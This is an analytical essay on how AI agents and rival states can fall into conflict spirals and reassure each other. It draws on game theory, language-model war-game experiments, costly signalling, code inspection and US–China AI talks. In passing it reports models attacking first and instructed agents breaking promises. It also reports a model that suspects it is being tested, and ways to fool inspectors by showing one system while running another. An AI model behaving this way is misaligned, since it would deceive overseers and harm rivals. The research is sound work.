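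So if two AI systems have grown more suspicious of each other, their developer cannot infer that either is biased. An unbiased adviser would tell a fearful government that its fears had become more justified, and the government might find the adviser's warning harder to dismiss than one from an excitable general.

Kydd also found that some security seekers can stop this by not building. This is especially likely for weak states and for states that an arms race or a war would badly hurt. In later work he concluded that tragic spirals, in which two security seekers fight, are probably a small share of all conflicts, and that the share should shrink as information improves.

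### Not knowing what the other side saw

Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute that last conclusion. They add "misunderstanding" to mistrust and misperception, meaning uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it trusts you. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought that nothing had changed, while China saw a serious escalation. A government that does not know that its rival saw an escalation cannot understand the rival's response.

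In their model, two sides meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Some sides are always aggressive, and the rest prefer peace. A peaceful move sometimes looks aggressive to the other side. Suppose peace is worth 1 in each round, mutual aggression 0, aggression against a peaceful side 0.5, and being the victim of it −2. Suppose also that 5% of peaceful moves look aggressive, and that each side initially sees a 10% chance that the other is always aggressive. With these numbers, a peaceful side moving first stays peaceful only while it puts that chance below about 30%.

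The first side makes a peaceful move and the second sees an attack. By Bayes' rule the second side's estimate jumps to 69%, so it turns hostile. The first side now sees hostility and does not know that its own move looked like an attack. Its rival might be an aggressor, might be responding to something it misperceived, or might have made a peaceful move that the first side misperceived. Allowing for all three possibilities, the first side's estimate is 53%. That is above 30%, so it turns hostile as well. Neither side ever sees anything to change its mind, so the conflict is permanent.

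Both calculations are correct, but neither side knows what the other saw. If both could see when a move had been misperceived, the first would recognise the second's hostility as an honest response and keep making peaceful moves until the second saw one correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful sides would then be certain to make peace eventually.

It also helps if each side remembers only the most recent move, because conflict then comes and goes in cycles. After many rounds, almost any two sides would have ended up in a conflict by accident, so a side can infer little about its rival from being in one, and it becomes sensible to try peace again. With the numbers above, this happens every six rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which stopped and restarted for a century after 1851.

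Better information does not remove the problem, although Kydd expected it to. If 1% of peaceful moves look hostile instead of 5%, a hostile-looking move becomes much stronger evidence of a bad rival, so the sides wait 26 rounds before trying peace again. The share of rounds with some hostility falls only from about 16% to 12%, and it would stay near 12% however rare the errors became.

The model assumes that each side cares only about the current round, which rules out patience as a way to escape the spiral. Even so, it suggests that an AI agent with a complete private record of every past offence could be worse at making peace than one that forgets. If two companies' security agents kept probing each other's networks, a shared log of what each agent had detected would help the companies more than more accurate detectors would. In Payne's games, where accidents also set off suspicion, no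 side that had an accident told its rival about it, though it could have.

### Language models in a game of attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin put language models in a situation close to the ones these theories describe. In each period, two agents each chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked attacking alone as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents did not know that the game would stop after ten periods.

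Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, 20 for each model in each of four versions. One version had a third player, in another the players were told that there would be exactly ten periods, and in another they could send messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
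| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A third player gives each agent one more rival that might strike first. If the players know which period is last, they have no reason for restraint in it, and therefore none in the period before, and so on back to the start. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking. All the versions had the same ten-period limit, so only the players' knowledge of it changed.

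These wars had almost nothing to do with misread motives. Of the 52 wars in the basic game, 51 began in the first period, before the rival had done anything. The payoffs were also those of a prisoner's dilemma, so even an agent that felt safe stood to gain by attacking. GPT-5 cited both fear and temptation at different times, writing in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". The study is good evidence that models will strike first out of fear or temptation, but it cannot show which mattered more, because either would lead to the same move. Making mutual restraint the best outcome would have removed the temptation.

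The agents' private reasoning does not settle the question either. Chupilkin classified about 51% of the entries in the basic game as hopes for continued cooperation and 28% as precaution or pre-emption. But a peaceful game produced 20 entries, while a game with a war in the first period produced only two, so roughly five sixths of the entries came from games without a war.

When agents could send messages, the number of wars beginning in the first period fell from 51 to 33, even though agents could not read each other's messages until the following period. Only one war began later. Either the prospect of talking or the changed instructions must have made some agents more willing to wait. Some GPT-5 agents later proposed that whoever wanted to end the peace should announce it a turn ahead, but this rule could have prevented few wars, since even pairs that could not send messages hardly ever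 fought after the first period.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found almost the opposite result. Models cooperated 89 to 95% of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages and a hidden end after 15 rounds. One likely reason is that a player could survive a betrayal and respond to it, whereas in Chupilkin's game the first attack was final. The wording may have mattered too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing for such effects by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying how the prompt describes the agent, the game and the past. Chupilkin's checks compared models with one another but did not vary the wording.

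### One error between two retaliators

When a game continues after an attack, players can deter each other by retaliating. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players using it cooperate indefinitely if nothing goes wrong. In the table below, A means to cooperate in the third round but defects by mistake.

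| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects (error) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| B | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

B retaliates in the fourth round, A retaliates for that in the fifth, and they keep taking turns until there is another error. The same thing happens if A cooperates and B mistakes this for a defection. Each player is responding fairly to the other's last move, and neither assumes anything about the other's motives.

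Suppose a player gets 5 points for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The feud reduces each player's average from 3 points per round to 2.5. Further errors can end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. However rare the errors are, over a long enough game the average falls to 2.25, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin.

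A generous version of tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. With these payoffs, it can forgive up to a third of them without making an occasional betrayal profitable. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the defector gets 0 instead of 3. When the chance of forgiveness is f, the expected loss is 3(1 − f), which is at least 2 only if f is no more than one third.

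With that much forgiveness, an error leads to two acts of retaliation on average. If 1% of moves go wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round, close to the 3 they would get without errors. But a generous player does worse against one who always defects. After the first round, ordinary tit-for-tat gets 1 point a round from such a player, while the generous version averages 0.67 and raises the exploiter's average from 1 to 2.33. Whether a system would want to be generous therefore depends on whether it expects mostly honest errors or mostly exploiters, so its estimate of the rival's motives matters again.

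Waiting for more evidence is another way to avoid feuds. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) proves that patient players can sustain cooperation by retaliating only when a statistical test suggests that the other has broken an agreement. For example, if an honest rival defects by accident in 10% of rounds, a player could wait for six defections in 20 rounds before retaliating. An honest rival would reach six only about 1% of the time, while one that defected half the time would do so 98% of the time. A careful cheat could still defect five times in every 20 rounds without triggering retaliation.

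### How language models respond to errors

Language models do not seem to settle reliably on the generous version. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small model by current standards, play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves flipped at random. Agents that were told only to earn points, and could not talk to each other, played more harshly than tit-for-tat. After a round of mutual defection, they tried to return to cooperation only 9% of the time.

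In one silent game, the agents cooperated until one defected in the sixth round to test the other. They then fell out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The feud began with a deliberate test rather than an error, but it continued as the tit-for-tat table shows. Their conclusions about each other were also self-fulfilling, so it would be hard to call them wrong.

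When the agents could send messages, they returned to cooperation 22% of the time. In one game, after two rounds of mutual defection, an agent wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on, and both did in the next round. The messages were credible, since agents not told to deceive broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate.

Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises. In the two-player game this mostly hurt the deceivers, because their partners stopped trusting them. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, where nobody could punish one player without harming the rest, messages raised a deceiver's payoff among three well-meaning agents from 3.76 to 7.13 per round. Random errors make this kind of deception easier, because a deceiver can claim that its last defection was an accident.

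Larger models may be more forgiving. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models began by cooperating, retaliated when provoked, showed some generosity, and detected changes in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. Cooperation also seems to depend on the developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models become alike in purely competitive games, but their cooperation still varies between providers and generations.

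A developer could instead have a model write a complete strategy in advance, and inspect it before use. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. When asked for cooperative or neutral strategies, the models mostly wrote versions of tit-for-tat, broadly speaking, and these cooperated with one another in nearly every round when no moves went wrong. But a single error can set off repeated retaliation between such strategies. Some of the aggressive strategies partly addressed this problem by trying to cooperate again after several rounds of mutual defection. An inspector could look for a rule like that, which is harder to do with a model that makes a new decision each round.

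### Speed and copies

Rare errors happen often in fast systems. If one move in 10,000 goes wrong, a government that makes one move a month would make an error about once every 800 years, while an agent that moves once a second would make one about every three hours. Speed also lets two agents end a feud quickly, so it does little harm if each act of retaliation is small and forgiveness is likely. Speed is much more dangerous when one act cannot be undone, as in Chupilkin's game, because the agents may reach that act before a person notices the first error.

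The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated systems can make each other's behaviour worse. An investment company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the American stock market, at a pace set without regard to price or time. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, though together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other buyers withdrew, and prices collapsed within minutes. The exchange's safety system then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which their price began to recover.

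The trading programs did not model each other's motives, so they could not have misread them. A pause in trading helped, and the exchange they all used could impose one. Rival states have no equivalent body to impose a pause, so they would have to build delays into their own agents and trust each other to keep those delays in place.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 agents guard different networks and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a routine event for an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more respond to the same event is less than one in ten million. If they are copies that all interpret the event in the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 100 respond. To a rival, 100 simultaneous responses would look centrally ordered.

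The individual actions can even be harmless. Tirapongprasert and colleagues mention a 2026 finding that power grids on five continents share a faint disturbance once a minute, because battery backup units run self-tests on synchronised clocks. Nobody intended the disturbance, and no single battery is faulty.

Copies of the same system may still act differently from each other. A system facing its own copy could ask what it would do in the other's place, which would remove some of the uncertainty that drives Baliga and Sjöström's model. But in Chupilkin's experiment, each model appears to have played against copies of itself, and in 25 of the 52 wars in the basic game, one copy attacked while the other, with practically the same instructions, did nothing. A copy that expected the other to do as it did would have been wrong in those games, and the one that held back got the worst outcome on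 the list.

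## How an AI system could show that its build-up is defensive

Messages can help prevent a conflict, as they did in Chupilkin's games, but a promise of peace is weak evidence because an expansionist would make it too. A security seeker is more convincing if it does something that an expansionist would lose too much by imitating. Political scientists call this a costly signal.

### Acts an expansionist would avoid

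Suppose an observer is 60% sure that its rival is a security seeker, and expects only security seekers to hold back. In the assurance game, it must be at least two thirds sure that the rival will hold back before it does the same, so it builds. The rival could give up some weapons that are useful mainly for attack. A security seeker would lose 1 point in protection. An expansionist would lose 3, because it would also give up what it hoped to win with those weapons. If the concession persuades the observer to hold back, either kind of rival gains 2 points. A security seeker therefore gains 1 point overall and an expansionist loses 1, so only a security seeker would make the concession.

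If an expansionist lost less than 2 by making the concession, both kinds of rival would make it and the observer would learn nothing. Neither would make it if a security seeker lost more than 2. An imperfect signal would still be useful. Even if a third of expansionists made the concession, seeing it would raise the observer's estimate that the rival is a security seeker from 60% to 82%.

The security seeker takes a risk too, because the observer may be an expansionist that ignores the concession. If the chance of a good response is q, the security seeker gains 2q − 1 on average from the concession, which is positive only when q is above one half. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory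 experiments and found that the signals had effects in the direction it predicts.

An AI developer could send a credible signal of defensive intent by reporting the software flaws that its models find. A security seeker gives up little by reporting a flaw, since the repair also protects its own systems, but an expansionist gives up a way into other people's systems. A rival could search the same software to estimate how many flaws the developer was keeping secret. If the rival found 50 flaws and believed that the developer's tools find about 90% of such flaws, it would expect a developer that reported everything to have reported about 45 of the 50, and one that kept half of its discoveries secret to have reported 22 or 23. This check would not detect a developer that held back only its two or three most dangerous discoveries.

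### Concessions in small steps

In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reassure a rival without risking much at once. One side announces a small concession that the other can verify, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has agreed to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If the other side tries to take advantage, the first side resists and later offers another concession. The first side always keeps enough force to retaliate against an attack.

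A small concession is weaker evidence than a large one, but the evidence from several small concessions accumulates. If every security seeker makes each concession and half of the remaining expansionists refuse each one, an observer that starts out 60% confident that a system is a security seeker will be 75% confident after one concession, 86% after two and 92% after three.

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions show that a signal is more convincing when the sender gives up more. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half, although the United States went on testing. American officials dismissed the pause as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and was giving up little. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and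 Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed such forces. Kydd argues that Gorbachev won American trust only through costly signals such as these cuts and the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

The Soviet Union was running out of money, so any Soviet leader might have made cuts, but an expansionist would probably have cut the forces that were least useful for attack.

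An observer that reciprocates every concession can make concessions weaker evidence that a rival is defensive. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which reliable rewards give hostile states a strong reason to cooperate too. The observer gets more cooperation in the short run but learns less about which rivals it can trust.

### Letting a rival look inside

A rival could examine an AI system's code and weights, whereas governments cannot let rivals read their leaders' minds. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced systems could let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood the systems' commitments.

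Every security seeker would prove its good intentions if doing so had no drawbacks, but some stay silent because the proof would also expose a weakness. An observer therefore can't assume that every silent rival is an expansionist. Suppose that 80 of 100 possible rivals are security seekers, 20 of whom have a weakness that an inspection would expose, and the other 20 rivals are expansionists. The 20 vulnerable security seekers and the 20 expansionists all stay silent. Because half of the silent rivals are expansionists, the observer arms against all 40. The vulnerable security seekers would have been better off if nobody could prove anything, since the observer would then have estimated an 80% chance that any given rival was a security seeker and would not have armed.

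*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a war that starts for this reason. Country A offers to divide a territory with Country B but does not know how strong B's army is. To use invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and B would win 70% of the time with a strong army and 30% with a weak one. A strong B expects 0.6 from war and rejects anything less, while a weak B would accept 0.2. If A is 80% sure that B is weak, offering 0.2 gives A 0.68 on average, and offering 0.6 gives it only 0.4. A therefore offers 0.2, and if B is strong, it rejects the offer and goes to war.

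If a strong B could prove its strength and settle for 0.65, both sides would do better than in a war. B would get 0.65 instead of 0.6, and A would get 0.35 instead of 0.2. But B has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measured its army would also learn which. If a sneak attack there would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, the settlement is worth only 0.35 to B, so B prefers war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its secrets only if A has committed not to exploit them. They suggest that AI systems could do this by putting copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. The copies report the settlement and whatever information both sides allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. A and B could agree on 0.65 this way without A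 learning the weak point. Copies could also report on motives, for example by confirming that neither system would attack a rival that held back.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose a similar box for business secrets. An inventor's AI agent and an investor's could negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer meant to keep out even the computer's owner. The inventor's agent would explain the invention, and if there were no deal, the hardware would delete everything. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, whereas agents in such hardware could.

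Secure hardware can protect a secret only up to a certain value. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, several hardware providers each hold part of the secret and would have to collude to steal it. If three of them had to collude, each had a 50% chance of leaving evidence, and the penalty was $10 million, a secret worth up to $210 million would be safe. The weights of a leading military AI system could be worth far more, and few penalties would deter a government that controlled the hardware.

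Another option is a single model that receives both sides' secrets and outputs only the answer to an agreed question. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues for this approach, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes how to run such a model in secure hardware. Rival states would still have to agree on who builds the model.

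### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by replacing its copy with a different program. But the program defects against a rival whose code differs by a single character, even if that rival would behave identically.

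A more forgiving program, published by Caspar Oesterheld in 2019, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that move. The small probability stops the programs from simulating each other forever. At 5%, the simulations go about 20 levels deep on average. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that always defected against this one would average 2.1 points, while one that cooperated would get 3.

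DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this program to players with secrets. Their version discloses its secrets if the other program discloses its own and cooperates in return. When the small probability is 1%, a program that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Their version also gets no information about how deep in the simulations it is, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real game.

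Language models can now read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs had no telltale class names or comments, and 84% when every name was scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

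Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote misleading code, and they exploited cooperative agents only moderately. In a simulation of which agents would spread over time, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both. Being able to read each other's code therefore allowed agents to cooperate but didn't ensure that they would.

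Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. One player at a time read another's strategy, then decided whether to share a sum equally with that player or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted the strategies and made the decisions. Of nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing came second to last with 48.1, and always keeping the money came last with 40.4.

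A strategy that others misread as selfish lost a lot, since receiving one share was worth about as much as giving up five. When Glass had two other models repeat the decisions, all three agreed on 76 of the 81. The logic of the winning strategy also has a gap. If two players each share only with those who would share with them, they could consistently both share or both refuse. Claude chose sharing, but rival systems would not have a common judge to choose for them.

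### Whether models believe proof of safety

A guarantee reassures a model only if the model takes it into account. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions. They varied the information each model had about its surroundings, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how much of the invention the agent revealed.

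| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It was in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It was in secure hardware, and a check confirmed this | 0.47 |
| It was in secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed check. After a successful check, seven became more open and three became less open. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The check was fake and none of the models ran in secure hardware, so the three models that became less open happened to be right, although they had no way to detect this.

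Two systems with this habit would notice evidence of danger more readily than they would accept proof of safety. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let models negotiate privately in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

Other arrangements have worked better. *CoopEval* (2026) tested four ways to help language models cooperate in games where each could gain by being selfish. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models defected without such help, and contracts and mediators increased cooperation most. Both need a way to make players keep their word, which rival states usually lack.

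### What an inspection can miss

Inspecting an AI system exposes more than inspecting a warship does, because the inspector may leave with a copy of the system. A rival with the weights could privately search for inputs that make the system ignore an attack. Conditional disclosure prevents this only as long as the box is secure.

The owner could also show one system and use another. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as one practical obstacle, since a system has to demonstrate that the code it shared controls its behaviour.

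Even an honest inspection can quickly go out of date, because an owner can retrain a system after the inspectors leave, and an advanced system might change its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AGI could have reason to change its goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. It might make itself reliably peaceful to win a rival's trust, but the same ability would let it change back. Clifton suggests that two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Each would then have to hand power over to it and check that the other had done so.

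Researchers also cannot yet read motives reliably from a network's weights. The rule in Tennenholtz's program fits on one line, whereas a network's goals are spread over billions of numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

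A fairly accurate method could even make things worse. If 10% of rivals are expansionists and an inspection classifies 90% of each kind correctly, then out of 100 rivals it would flag 9 of the 10 expansionists and 9 of the 90 security seekers. An observer that acted on the result would arm against 18 rivals, half of them harmless.

An observer could test the system's behaviour instead. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent frontier model often considered during such tests that it might be being tested. Good behaviour is then weaker evidence, because a hostile system that suspected a test would also behave well.

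### Whether capable systems would avoid these conflicts

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if the two sides can disclose secrets conditionally and bind themselves to agreements, at least one equilibrium wastes nothing. Very capable AI systems might have both abilities, in which case secrets would seem to give them no reason to fight.

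Clifton gives three reasons for doubt. AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another. Building a more transparent system may take time, during which a less scrupulous rival could pull ahead. And some systems may be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

The proof also allows wasteful equilibria alongside the good ones, as in the assurance game, because it covers nearly every outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure without the other's help. Two systems could also commit themselves in advance to incompatible demands. Clifton adds that partial progress might be harmful, because systems that could make credible threats might make more of them.

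These doubts seem decisive for the systems likely to exist first. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' networks, while methods for inspecting an AI's motives are still mostly theoretical. The optimistic argument is more plausible for later systems that can redesign themselves, if they get through the earlier period without a war.

This is a good reason for developers to make arrangements in advance. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that people cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate. For example, developers could agree on a common format for commitments before training their systems, which would otherwise be unable to read each other's commitments.

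### Checking computing power

Governments can check some things without reading an AI system's motives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a government could confirm that a rival trained a model as declared. The developer records the training, and the two sides rerun a small part of the training in a data centre both trust to check whether this produces the expected weights. The inspecting side learns whether the results match without seeing the model.

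The report rates this as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to six years to develop. Both sides would need to be confident that no secrets could leak from the data centre. Better chip security could provide that assurance but might require a lot of research. A simpler approach would be to limit how much information could leave the building and employ staff who have little outside contact.

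Spot checks are good at catching large deceptions. If a developer had falsified 5% of its record, rerunning 50 randomly chosen parts would reveal this 92% of the time. If it had falsified only 0.1%, the chance of catching it would be 5%, and a small amount of hidden training might change how a model treats a rival. According to the report, more than one training record might also lead to the same weights.

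Checks of this kind would still make it easier to trust agreements about the size of a build-up. A government that could confirm its rival had stopped at an agreed limit would have less need to guess why the rival wanted computing power.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China began to discuss these risks in 2026. In September they held their first AI dialogue under President Trump (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government published its own account (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

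The American and Chinese written accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), largely match. In both, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange would take place by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, describes China's account of the talks, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

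After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

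Bessent's account is weak as a signal of peaceful intent. The promise is easy to make, and neither country can easily check whether a person took part in the other's decisions. An expansionist would also agree to an incident channel, but the channel can still be useful. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two peaceful sides fall into a permanent conflict because neither knows what the other saw, and a quick explanation could prevent that.

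But a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. If the website had been Chinese, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report until the company disclosed the intrusion. An incident channel therefore works only if companies detect intrusions by their own agents and report them quickly.

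An expansionist could abuse the channel by calling every intrusion an accident. A report is much more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Such a report is a costly signal, because a spy who wanted to keep the access would have stayed silent.

Someone also has to act on the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

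### The price of reassuring an expansionist

A security seeker that makes a concession to an expansionist loses whatever it gave up and may also invite further demands, as GPT-5.2's restraint did in Payne's games. The more it would lose to an expansionist, the more confident it must be that its rival is not one before it concedes anything. The main advantage of Osgood's small steps is that they keep the possible loss low while the rival's motives are least certain.

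A less obvious drawback of mutual inspection is that an expansionist that can read a system's code learns exactly how much it can get away with. If the system retaliates only after a third intrusion, the expansionist can safely intrude twice. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this, but secrecy is part of what makes the system frightening. A security seeker could use conditional disclosure to prove that it will not attack first and that it will respond to an attack, without revealing the point at which it responds.

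Some reassuring steps would help a security seeker even if its rival turned out to be expansionist. For example, reporting software flaws also closes the same holes in the security seeker's own networks. The benefit depends on how quickly it installs the repairs, since an attacker can study a published repair and use the flaw against anyone who has not installed it.
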